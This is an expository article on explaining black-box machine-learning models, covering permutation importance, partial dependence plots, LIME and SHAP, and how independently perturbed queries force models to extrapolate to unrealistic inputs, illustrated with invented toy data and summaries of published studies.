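# Explaining black-box models with real data: avoiding unreliable predictions and preserving correlations between features

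## How explainers question a black-box model

A machine-learning model is a function that takes a list of inputs, called features, and returns a prediction. A model of personal income might take age, years of schooling and occupation. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions come close to the known outcomes in a collection of past cases, the training data. A person can see how a short linear formula makes a prediction by reading its parameters, but a neural network or a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees) has far too many parameters for that. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) note in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that this problem remains even when the code and every coefficient are available.

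People often study a trained model only through its inputs and outputs, in which case it is called a black-box model. An explainer is a method that describes how the model's output depends on its features. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) describe the common approach, which is to treat the model as a closed system, manipulate the input data and analyse the resulting predictions. Each input that an explainer gives the model to get a prediction is called a query.

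An explainer can reveal faults in a model that its accuracy doesn't show. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out posts right. The paper's explainer, LIME, showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

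A local explanation concerns a single prediction, while a global explanation concerns the model's average behaviour over a dataset. Molnar and colleagues divide global explanations into feature importance, which ranks features by their relevance to the predictions, and feature effect, which shows how the prediction changes as a feature changes. Permutation importance and the partial dependence plot are popular methods for importance and effect, respectively, and LIME and SHAP are widely used local methods. All four alter feature values and record the result. A smaller group of real-data explainers uses the model's predictions only at observed data points. *Explaining any black box model using real data* (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method, SLISE.

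### Six people and two kinds of distribution

The small table below illustrates the queries using six invented people. The model is also invented and predicts yearly income from the three features.

| Person | Age | Years of schooling | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 3 | no |
| Bruno | 19 | 13 | no |
| Carla | 34 | 17 | no |
| David | 47 | 12 | no |
| Elsa | 68 | 11 | yes |
| Frank | 74 | 16 | yes |

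Age and retirement go together here, as a count by age group shows.

| | Retired | Not retired | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 and over | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The marginal distribution of a feature is its distribution regardless of the other features. The bottom row shows this for retirement, with one person in three retired. The conditional distribution is the feature's distribution given the values of the others. The two rows above show this for retirement given age, with nobody under 30 retired and half of the rest retired. If age and retirement were independent, all three rows would show the same proportions, and it would not matter which distribution one used.

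Suppose a program draws an age group from the marginal distribution of age, then independently draws a retirement status from the marginal distribution of retirement. It produces a retired person under 30 with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. A program that draws the status from its conditional distribution given the age group never produces one from these data. The first program uses independent perturbation, which means it sets features without regard to the values of the others.

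A combination of feature values can be missing from a table because the sample happened not to include it or because it never occurs. The table above has no retired 61-year-old, but there are plenty of them, and a larger sample would include some. It has no retired nine-year-old because there are none. The set of inputs that a data distribution can produce is called its support, which here includes the retired 61-year-old but not the retired nine-year-old.

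### Permutation importance

The oldest version of this procedure comes from Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001). Each tree in a forest learns from a random sample of the training cases, and the cases left out are called its "out-of-bag" cases. Breiman randomly shuffled the values of one variable among these cases and ran them down the tree. He did this for every tree and every variable, let the trees vote on each case, and compared the resulting predictions with the true classes. A variable's importance is the percentage by which shuffling it raises the misclassification rate over the rate with all variables intact. In one example, the forest predicts the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest trained on that vote alone had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as that of a forest trained on all 16.

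The procedure does not depend on trees. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write it for any model $f$:

$$VI_j=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[L\big(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)-L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th row of the data, $y_i$ is its true outcome, $L$ measures the error of a prediction, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is the same row after a random shuffle of column $j$. The explainer queries the model with these altered rows. Each row keeps one person's real values in every column except $j$, where it takes another person's real value. In effect, the shuffle draws that value from the marginal distribution of feature $j$.

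Shuffling the retirement column of the six-person table assigns its two "yes" entries to random rows, and with probability 0.6 at least one lands on Anna or Bruno. Shuffling the age column is worse, because in five shuffles out of six, Anna's age of 9 goes to someone with at least eleven years of schooling. Hooker and Mentch give a starker example, in which measuring how much pregnancy matters in a model that also includes gender involves evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

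A feature can get a high importance score without holding information that the others lack, as Breiman had already noticed. In a diabetes dataset, the second variable scored as by far the most important, followed by the eighth and the sixth. A forest that used only the second variable had an error of 29.7%, against 23.1% for one that used all the variables. Adding the eighth reduced the error only to 29.4%, while adding the sixth instead, despite its lower score, reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman explained this with the example of two identical variables. A forest picks each about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount, but once the forest has one of them, the other adds nothing.

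### Partial dependence plots

Permutation importance gives one number per feature and says nothing about direction. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, proposed a curve. Choose a feature $j$ and a value $v$, write $v$ into column $j$ of every row, query the model on all the rows, and average the predictions:

$$PD_j(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i^{v,j})$$

where $x_i^{v,j}$ is row $i$ with feature $j$ set to $v$. Repeating this for a range of values gives the plot. All the other features keep the values they had, so the average runs over their marginal distribution, whatever $v$ is.

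At the left-hand end of the income model's age curve, $v=9$, one of the six queries is Anna. The other five are nine-year-olds with 11 to 17 years of schooling, two of them retired. So five of the six predictions averaged there are for children who could not exist. Unlike the shuffle, this involves no chance, so every plot over these six rows includes the same five children. The rows are less strange at the other end, $v=74$. Anna becomes a 74-year-old with three years of schooling who has not retired, and such people exist.

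Friedman's own demonstration was similar. He modelled income from 9,409 questionnaires that shoppers in the San Francisco Bay Area had filled out, and plotted it against features including age, education and occupation. One of the occupations was "Retired". By the definition above, its bar comes from predictions for all respondents with their occupation set to retired, including the youngest. This did little harm here because his model added up a separate contribution from each feature, so the values in the other columns moved the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. When features interact in the model, unlikely combinations of values can change the shape too.

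Friedman also wrote down the conditional version, which averages over the values the other features take when feature $j$ equals $v$. He objected that the curve would then show both the model's dependence on the feature and apparent dependencies that come only from that feature's association with the others.

### LIME

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain the prediction for a single case $x$, it creates many altered versions of the case, collects the model's predictions for them, gives each a weight according to its closeness to $x$, and fits a simple model to the weighted results. That simple model is the surrogate, and its coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues choose a linear surrogate $g$ that minimises

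$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off, and $z'$ is a simplified description of the query $z$ in zeros and ones. The term $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity, which they use to make the surrogate sparse: it may use at most $K$ features, so that a person can read it. When the case is a text, $z'$ records which words remain, and the queries are copies of the text with words taken out at random. When it is an image, they are copies with patches greyed out. Queries of this kind are cheap. In their experiments, explaining a prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 queries took less than three seconds on a laptop.

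Data in a table need a different way of making queries, since one cannot simply delete a person's age. Garreau and von Luxburg set out what the default code does with numerical features:

1. It divides the range of each feature into bins, by default four, with about the same number of training cases in each, and stores the mean and variance of the values in every bin.
2. To make a query it goes through the features in turn. For each it picks a bin at random, all bins being equally likely, and then draws a value inside the bin from a truncated normal distribution with the stored mean and variance.
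3. It marks each feature 1 if the query landed in the same bin as the case under explanation, and 0 if not. These marks are the $z'$ of the formula above.
4. It gives the query the weight $\exp(-m/2\nu^2)$, where $m$ is the number of zeros and $\nu$ is a width that the user can set, and fits the linear surrogate to the marks.

Each feature's bin is chosen independently, and the same pair's earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), describes the bin numbers as independent samples. The LIME package's documentation describes a simpler method, which draws numerical features from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the training data, and categorical features according to the training distribution. Both methods sample each column separately.

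With quartile bins on the six-person table, the lowest age bin runs from 9 to about 23 and the highest schooling bin from about 15 to 17 years. One query in sixteen combines these two bins and, because each bin is represented by its mean, describes a 14-year-old with 16.5 years of schooling. Weighting queries by their closeness to the case being explained does not remove such unrealistic people. If that case is Anna, a query can fall in her bins for age and schooling but draw "yes" for retirement, which has a probability of one in three. The resulting retired child differs from Anna in one feature, so $m=1$, and with $\nu=1$ the query's weight is 0.61. A query that resembles Frank, an ordinary pensioner, differs from her in all three features and gets a lower weight, 0.22, because closeness is measured feature by feature.

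### SHAP

LIME's inventors picked its weights by judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked whether some choice was better founded. They considered all explanations that assign one number to each feature and add the numbers up. Only one such explanation meets three conditions they thought desirable, the first being that the numbers, together with a base value, sum exactly to the prediction. It is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a total among contributors by averaging what each adds to every possible group of the others. For a model with the set of features $N$, $d$ in number, the share of feature $i$ is

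$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every group $S$ of features that leaves out $i$. The value function $v(S)$ defines what the model is taken to predict when only the features in $S$ are known, so the bracket is the change in that prediction when feature $i$ becomes known too. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ if the features arrive in random order.

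With two features there are only two orders, each with probability one half, and the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big]$$

and the mirror image for $\phi_2$. Suppose that the income model uses only age and retirement, that the case under explanation is Elsa, and that absent features take their values from a single background person, Anna. The model then needs four queries. The predictions, in thousands a year, are again invented.

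| Known about Elsa | Query | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | age 9, not retired | 0 |
| age | age 68, not retired | 44 |
| retirement | age 9, retired | 20 |
| both | age 68, retired | 26 |

Age receives ½(44 − 0) + ½(26 − 20) = 25, and retirement receives ½(20 − 0) + ½(26 − 44) = 1. The shares sum to 26, the difference between Elsa's prediction and Anna's. By this calculation, retirement hardly matters. But both shares depend on the prediction for the third row, a retired nine-year-old. If the model had returned 0 for that row instead of 20, age would have received 35 and retirement −9, even though the predictions for people who could exist would be the same.

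Sarpong and Commey give an even smaller example, the model $f=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, each feature gets an attribution of one half. To compute this, the explainer also queries the model at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the two features are always equal in the data, both of these points lie outside the data's support.

Most of what separates one Shapley method from another lies in the choice of $v$. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional distribution: $v(S)$ is the expected prediction given the known features, $E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$. This is hard to compute, so they approximate it by assuming that the features are independent, which allows them to fill in the absent ones from their marginal distribution:

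$$v(S)\approx E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the absent features. In practice this means pasting the known values into a set of background rows and averaging the predictions. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two definitions agree only for mutually independent features, and that Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, uses the marginal one by default.

Explaining Anna's prediction with all three features and the whole six-person table as background takes 48 queries, because the explainer pastes each of the eight groups of known features into each of the six rows. Twelve of these queries describe nine-year-olds who are retired, have at least eleven years of schooling, or both. A further shortcut in the same paper also assumes that the model is linear and pastes the known values into a single average row. In this table, the average row has an age of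 almost 42, twelve years of schooling and a retirement value of one third. If only Anna's age is known, the query describes a nine-year-old with twelve years of schooling and a retirement value of one third.

The number of groups doubles with every added feature, and beyond about twenty features nobody can usually afford to go through them all. Kernel SHAP therefore takes a sample of groups and fits a weighted linear surrogate to the results, much as LIME does, but with weights that recover the Shapley values. If $|z'|$ of the $d$ features are known, the weight is

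$$\pi(z')=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

which is largest for groups that contain almost none or almost all of the features. This saves queries. It does not alter the way the method makes them.

### Two questions about the invented people

*LIME and Sampling*, a text from LMU Munich, observes that almost all machine-learning models are well defined on the whole input space, so they return a prediction for an unrealistic row as they would for any other, without an error message. It warns that many such rows close to the case being explained could distort the surrogate, although its writers did not run into this problem in their own work.

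Can anyone rely on the income a model predicts for a retired nine-year-old? And what does an explanation lose when the explainer changes correlated features independently?

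## Where a model's predictions can be relied on

Developers estimate a model's error by comparing its predictions with the known outcomes of cases they held back from training. These cases usually come from the same distribution as the training data, so the estimate applies only to further cases from that distribution. The income model also returns a figure for a retired nine-year-old, but developers can't measure the error of that figure because the held-back data contains no such person with a known income.

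The region of reliable prediction is the set of inputs with enough training cases nearby to determine the model's prediction. Predicting for an input with little or no training data nearby is called extrapolation, and an input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution. How many cases are needed, and how near they must be, depends on the model and on how quickly the outcome changes from one case to the next, so the region has no sharp boundary. Predictions outside it deserve little trust because, as Björklund and colleagues explain, a black-box model is likely to depend on patterns in its training data that an out-of-distribution input may not follow.

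### Impossible, rare and missing inputs

Perturbing features independently produces unrealistic inputs, which *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) describes as unlikely, physically impossible or even logically impossible.

A logically impossible input contradicts itself, like a patient whose minimum oxygen saturation is higher than their average. Mase and colleagues also describe a table with one column for whether a person has children and another for whether their first child is a boy. Shuffling either column can produce a childless person with a first-born son. A physically impossible input does not contradict itself but could not exist. *Multiple Imputation and Synthetic Data Generation with the R package NPBayesImputeCat* (2020) gives the example of a son older than his biological father. The retired nine-year-old fits this category only loosely,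 because the rules on work and pensions are what exclude such a person.

Other inputs are possible but very rare, such as the one a program creates by giving the youngest defendant in a set of criminal records the largest number of prior arrests in that set. Finally, some ordinary inputs, like the retired 61-year-old, happen to be missing from the sample.

| Input | Example | Would a larger sample contain it? |
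|---|---|---|
| Logically impossible | minimum oxygen saturation above the average | never |
| Physically impossible | son older than his biological father | never |
| Possible but very rare | youngest defendant with the most prior arrests | perhaps, if it were huge |
| Possible but missing from the sample | retired 61-year-old | probably |

Population synthesis expands a survey sample into a full artificial population. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (2019) calls possible combinations that are missing from the sample "sampling zeros" and impossible ones "structural zeros". Sampling zeros can be very common. *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (2025) counted 264,005 distinct combinations of attributes in a population and only 30,820 (11.67%) in a sample. The sample's combinations covered 56.35% of the population's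 members, so the other 44% or so had real combinations that were missing from the sample.

Whether an input is possible doesn't determine how well a model predicts it. If a table of several thousand people had no retired 61-year-old, it would still have retired people aged 60 and 62, and the model's prediction for the missing case would probably be about as good as its predictions for them. The young defendant with a very long record might exist and still have no similar case in the training data. An impossible input can also be close to real ones. A patient with an average oxygen saturation of 97.0 and a minimum of 97.1 cannot exist, but a model would very likely treat this row much like those of real patients with nearly constant readings. The worst queries are both impossible and far from any data, such as a nine-year-old with seventeen years of schooling.

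### Finding the edge of the support

An explainer could in principle discard every query outside the support. Mase and colleagues accept that algorithms exist for judging whether a point is out of distribution, but argue that none can reliably determine exactly where the support ends.

A combination of feature values that occurs in one person in 10,000 will be missing from a random sample of 5,000 people with probability $0.9999^{5000}\approx 0.61$, so its absence is weak evidence that the combination is impossible. Even if it is missing from 10,000 rows, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about three people in 10,000 have it. More rows lower this bound, but never to zero.

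Knowledge of the subject can rule out the older son and the childless parent, but it leaves many doubtful cases. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* notes that modellers sometimes exclude a combination as "impossible" when it is only very unlikely. *Testing the fit of relational models* (2016) suggests classifying the empty cells in a table more finely, with a separate class for combinations whose existence in the population is unknown. Continuous features have no such cells, and almost every new person has an exact combination of height, weight and blood pressure that hasn't been seen before. A detector must therefore measure how far the person is from the others, and someone must choose a cut-off.

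Mase and colleagues avoid the choice by using only observed rows. They concede that this rule excludes possible but unobserved inputs that could be useful. The rule also depends on clean data, because a data-entry error can create an impossible combination of feature values, just as shuffling values between rows can.

### Errors at observed cases

A prediction for an observed case can still be wrong. Björklund and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It labelled one review negative although the writer had called the film "not bad". The classifier received only word frequencies, so it had no information about word order. The review was a real text from the dataset, and having many other real reviews around it didn't supply that information. Predictions for observed cases can also be wrong because outcomes vary by chance or because the model is too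 simple for the pattern.

An observed case can be checked. Someone can read the review, see that the label is wrong and look for the reason. The explanation that Björklund and colleagues computed gave negative weights to "couldn't" and "bad", which exposed the fault. A review invented by randomly removing words may have no correct label to compare against.

### What the data leave open

The case against explaining a model with out-of-distribution queries can be set out in three steps:

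1. Training constrains a model only where there are data.
2. Two models can therefore agree on all the data and differ elsewhere.
3. An explanation that uses predictions from elsewhere can therefore differ between them, although no real case tells them apart.

Training reduces a model's errors on the training rows, but it doesn't correct the model's output for inputs far from all of them. The output there depends on the model's form. A straight line continues at the same slope, while a decision tree repeats the value of its outermost branch. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label an image "dog" whenever many random pixels are black. If an explainer blacks out pixels, much of its explanation of a real dog photograph would reflect this tendency.

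A general recipe for models that agree on all the data comes from Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Suppose that $d$ underlying quantities generate $n$ features, with $d$ smaller than $n$ and very little noise. The data then lie on a $d$-dimensional surface, called a manifold, inside the $n$-dimensional space of possible inputs, and satisfy $n-d$ equations of the form

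$$\Psi_k(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=0$$

For example, in a survey taken on the last day of one year, age plus year of birth minus the year of the survey is zero for everybody. Adding a multiple of one such expression to one of the inputs of any model leaves the predictions for real cases the same, because the expression is zero there, but can change predictions elsewhere. With $n$ inputs and $n-d$ equations, there are $n(n-d)$ separate ways of doing this, which can be combined in any proportions.

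The smallest example has two features that are always equal, so that $x_1-x_2=0$. Let the models be

$$f=x_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad g=x_1+10(x_1-x_2)=11x_1-10x_2$$

The two models agree on every case that can occur, but their coefficients are (1, 0) and (11, −10). A Shapley explanation of the case (3, 3) against a baseline of (0, 0) needs four queries.

| Query | Can it occur? | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
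| (0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | no | 3 | 33 |
| (0, 3) | no | 0 | −30 |
| (3, 3) | yes | 3 | 3 |

The two-feature formula gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ the shares 3 and 0 under $f$, and 33 and −30 under $g$. Both pairs add up to 3, as they must, and they differ only because of the two queries that cannot occur. A linear model without a constant term fits the data if and only if its coefficients sum to 1, so (½, ½) would fit just as well.

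A model can perform well on test data and still produce misleading explanations. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) consider a model that equals the true function wherever there are data. Its training and test errors are zero, but if it differs from the true function elsewhere, its Shapley values may be drastically different from those of the true function. If $f$ were the true function and $g$ the trained model, a scientist would see perfect accuracy and conclude that $x_2$ strongly lowers the outcome, when it has no effect. More generally, a model's behaviour at artificial points can make an explanation misleading about its behaviour on real cases.

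The argument shows that explanations can diverge, but not how often. Many training methods would never arrive at $g$. A linear regression that penalises large squared coefficients would give (½, ½), which differs from (1, 0) much less than $g$ does. Real features are also rarely exactly equal. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ differed by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.01, the predictions of $f$ and $g$ for real cases would typically differ by about 0.1. If chance variation in the outcome had a standard deviation of 1, that difference would reach two standard errors with roughly 400 cases. Close correlation can therefore make the two models hard to tell apart using the data, but not impossible.

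### A gap between two strips

Data can leave a model undetermined even when the features don't move together as they do in the example above. Björklund and colleagues illustrate this with a two-feature dataset whose points lie in two narrow strips, at $x_2\approx-1$ and $x_2\approx+1$. The task is to separate two classes. The rule is simple within each strip, and any sufficiently complex model should achieve high accuracy.

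Two different decision boundaries, the lines along which a classifier's prediction changes from one class to the other, can fit this dataset equally well, but the two models behave differently in the empty space outside the strips. An explainer that samples points uniformly around a case collects many predictions from that space, so its explanation follows the direction of the boundary there. With one boundary, the explanation of a case in the upper strip points in a direction that the data don't support and makes $x_2$ look more relevant. With the other boundary, this happens in the lower strip. Someone who received both explanations would conclude that the models work differently, although they handle the actual data equally well.

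The empty space here includes $x_2=0$, in the middle of that feature's range. Checking that each value in a query is within its feature's range would therefore not prevent extrapolation. Björklund and colleagues accept that an explanation based on such inputs is perfectly accurate for the model, but question its relevance to a user who never encounters them.

### What SHAP reveals when the data lie on a line

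So far the models have behaved alike on the data and received different explanations. One can also start from a single explanation and ask how many different behaviours on the data are compatible with it. This is the approach of Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, a paper since retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

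Their definition begins with a set $\mathcal F$ of functions that the model might be, given what the recipient already knows. Learning the prediction for a case $x_0$ reduces this set to $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$, the functions that return the same prediction there. The explanation reduces it further to $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$, the functions that would also have received the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is strictly less complex:

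$$R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}),\qquad R_n(\mathcal F)=E_x E_\sigma\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)$$

$R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Each of $n$ inputs $x_i$ drawn from the data distribution gets a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1 by coin toss, and $R_n$ is how closely the best function in the set matches these labels, averaged over many draws. Because the inputs come from the data distribution, the functions' values outside its support don't affect $R_n$.

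In the paper's manifold example, two features lie between 0 and 1 and are always equal, with the data spread evenly along the diagonal of a square. A grid divides the square into $k\times k$ cells. The recipient knows the grid and knows that the model is constant within each cell, takes values between −1 and 1, and averages zero over the data. The explainer computes exact SHAP values, using the marginal distribution for the absent features. Günther and colleagues prove that the explanation is then uninformative for every model, case and $n$.

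The proof can be illustrated on a ten-by-ten grid with data only in the ten diagonal cells. Besides the known overall average, the SHAP values of $x_0$ depend only on the 19 cells in its row and column. The only one of these that contains data is the cell containing $x_0$, where the recipient already knows the prediction. Any function that agrees with this prediction can be given the reported SHAP values by replacing its values in the other 18 cells with those of some function that has these SHAP values. Its values in the diagonal cells don't change, so its predictions for real cases stay the same. The explanation therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour on the data that was possible before.

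The result changes when the data fill the space. For $d$ features with positive probability density throughout the unit cube, and any function that is constant within each cell of the known grid, Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for every $n\ge k^d-1$. The SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, so the average can be calculated from them and the prediction. Suppose that the random inputs include one in every cell other than that of $x_0$. Their labels then determine the average of any function that matches them all. For some labels, this average differs from the one calculated from the SHAP values, so the explanation rules out a function that was possible before.

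Only the example on the diagonal fixes the average prediction in advance, so the comparison is less clean than it looks. Without that assumption, the recipient would learn the average from SHAP there too, which would be information about real cases. The construction with the 18 cells would still work for any function with the right average, so on the diagonal the recipient can learn only the model's average prediction over the data from SHAP, and nothing more about its behaviour on them. When the data fill the square, the row and column also contain real cases, and the SHAP values restrict the model's average predictions for those.

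Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even when the data have a density and so don't lie on a low-dimensional manifold. Apart from the average prediction, the SHAP values of $x_0$ depend only on the tree's predictions at points that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. When all features are continuous, other real cases almost surely share none, so a deep enough tree's predictions for them can differ greatly from its predictions at the points SHAP uses. If the density is positive everywhere and the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth, SHAP becomes informative for large enough $n$.

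## How permuting a feature forces a model to extrapolate

The earlier pairs of models that agreed on the data and differed elsewhere were contrived. Hooker and Mentch looked for problems in ordinary random forests and neural networks. Starting in 2007, several researchers had reported that permutation importance in forests overrates correlated features. Hooker and Mentch attributed this to extrapolation. Shuffling one of two correlated features creates rows with no training data nearby. The model predicts badly for those rows, and the errors raise the feature's importance score.

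### When shuffling does no harm

Their argument starts with a model for which the explanation comes out right. Let $f(x)=\hat\beta_0+\sum_j\hat\beta_jx_j$ be a linear model fitted by least squares, and let the loss be the squared error. Theorem 1 in the 2019 text gives the importance of feature $j$, averaged over all possible shuffles:

$$E_\pi VI_j=2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_{i=1}^n(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2$$

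The proof is short. If a shuffle changes row $i$'s value of feature $j$ by $d_i$, the prediction moves by $\hat\beta_jd_i$. Writing $r_i$ for the original error $y_i-f(x_i)$, the squared error changes by

$$(r_i-\hat\beta_jd_i)^2-r_i^2=\hat\beta_j^2d_i^2-2\hat\beta_jr_id_i$$

The last term vanishes when summed over the rows and averaged over the shuffles, because least squares leaves errors that sum to zero and are uncorrelated with every feature. This leaves $\hat\beta_j^2$ times the squared difference between randomly paired values of one column, and these squared differences add up on average to twice the column's sum of squares. No other column appears in the result, so correlations with other columns cannot affect it. The same theorem shows that the partial dependence plot of such a model is a straight line with slope $\hat\beta_j$.

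Shuffled rows are as unrealistic for a linear model as for any other, but they do no harm if the true relationship is also linear, because the model's straight line continues at the same slope. Hooker and Mentch conclude that permutation importance misleads only when the features are correlated and the model is flexible, a combination they describe as very common.

The theorem relies on the fitted coefficients, though, and correlation between features can make those unreliable. For the model $g=11x_1-10x_2$ from the example with two equal features, the formula gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ importances of 242 and 200 times the sum of squares, although $x_1$ alone predicts every real case equally well. Permutation importance is reliable for a linear model only if there are enough data to estimate its coefficients precisely.

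### Ten features and three kinds of model

To have a known answer to compare with, Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a linear function of ten features:

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0x_6+0.5x_7+0.8x_8+1.2x_9+1.5x_{10}+\varepsilon$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Every feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and all are independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are linked with a Gaussian copula. Their values come from drawing two normally distributed numbers with a chosen correlation and replacing each with its percentile, so both features remain uniform but rise and fall together.

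A uniform feature has a variance of 1/12, so Theorem 1 gives an importance of $\beta^2/6$ per row. Hooker and Mentch ranked the features from least important (1) to most important (10).

| Feature | Coefficient | Importance per row | Correct rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_6$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_7$ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 2 |
| $x_8$ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 3 |
| $x_1$ to $x_5$ | 1 | 0.167 | 6 (tied for 4 to 8) |
| $x_9$ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 9 |
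| $x_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 10 |

They drew 2,000 observations and trained a random forest, a neural network with one layer of 20 hidden nodes, and a linear model. They did this 50 times for each setting (a chart caption gives ten) and averaged the ranks. With independent features, all three kinds of model reproduced the correct order, including the five-way tie.

With a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still gave the correct order. The forests and networks now ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. All three kinds of model used the same data and the same shuffle, so the fault lies in the forests' and networks' predictions at the shuffled points. The correlation had little effect on the linear models' coefficients because the data had many rows and little noise. The standard error of the coefficients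 of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is only about 0.02.

A correlation of 0.9 is high, so Hooker and Mentch also varied it from 0 to 0.9, along with the number of observations from 100 to 5,000. They lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, which should place both below $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ in importance. In small samples, any correlation above zero pushed them above those three. As the sample grew, the error disappeared if the correlation was weak, but if it was strong, the average rank of the pair fell without ever going below 5. The correct rank is 4, because $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_8$ should tie.

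### What the models do in the empty corners

Hooker and Mentch traced the errors in a smaller example, in which $y=x_1+\varepsilon$ and $x_2$ has no influence. They drew 200 points with a correlation of 0.9 between the two features, trained a forest on them, and repeated this 100 times. On a plot of $x_2$ against $x_1$, the training points lie along the diagonal, while the shuffled points fill the square. The correct prediction depends only on $x_1$. The forests' predictions were close to correct near the diagonal, but in the two corners without training points they also changed with $x_2$.

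For each case, a decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf, the group of cases at the end of a branch. On this plot, each leaf is a rectangle that contains some training cases, so a leaf that covers an empty corner must stretch as far as the diagonal.

Permuting $x_2$ can give a case from the top right an $x_2$ value from the bottom left, producing the query (0.9, 0.1). In some trees, the leaf containing this point extends upwards to cases near (0.9, 0.9), so the tree correctly predicts about 0.9. In others, it extends left to cases near (0.1, 0.1), so the tree predicts about 0.1. If a third of the trees predict 0.1, the forest's average is 0.63. The squared error at this point rises from almost nothing to 0.07, and the whole increase counts towards the importance of $x_2$, a feature with no influence. Trees have such leaves because $x_2$ predicts the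 outcome nearly as well as $x_1$ among the real cases, so many trees split on it. When the features are independent, every query has training cases close by, so the leaves don't have to extend as far to include them.

This explains how a useless feature gains importance while accuracy falls, but in the ten-feature simulation $x_1$ and $x_2$ have equal effects and both gained importance. Hooker and Mentch give a further cause for that case, which is that correlated features with effects in the same direction produce a stronger joint signal. The variance of $x_1+x_2$ is about 0.17 when the features are independent and 0.32 when their correlation is 0.9. The trees therefore split on the pair more often, and their predictions flatten out less towards the edges of the data.

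Neural networks go wrong in another way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data of the same kind and found that predictions varied much more between networks in the corners than near the diagonal. They suspect that the cause is similar to what makes high-degree polynomials oscillate outside the range of the data. These fluctuations raise importance whether the predictions are too high or too low, because the loss squares the errors. If a network's predictions at the shuffled points scatter around the correct values with a standard deviation of 0.3, the squared error rises by 0.09 on average, even though the predictions are correct on average.

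The same errors affect partial dependence plots and individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots. An ICE plot draws a curve for each row, while a partial dependence plot shows only the average of those curves. In the two-feature example, each ICE curve followed the true relationship reasonably well where its row had training data nearby, but could be far from it elsewhere.

### Bias, and whose question it matters to

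*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, the revised version that Hooker, Mentch and Zhou published in 2021, is more careful about what counts as an error. Applying permutation importance to the true function still treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ as if either could change alone, which may be unrealistic, but no prediction is wrong. Whether the result is useful depends on the application. With a forest trained on data from that function, the result also includes the forest's errors at the shuffled points. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou call this additional error bias due to extrapolation. They credit the idea to a 2007 paper by Hooker, although the 2019 text presented it as probably new.

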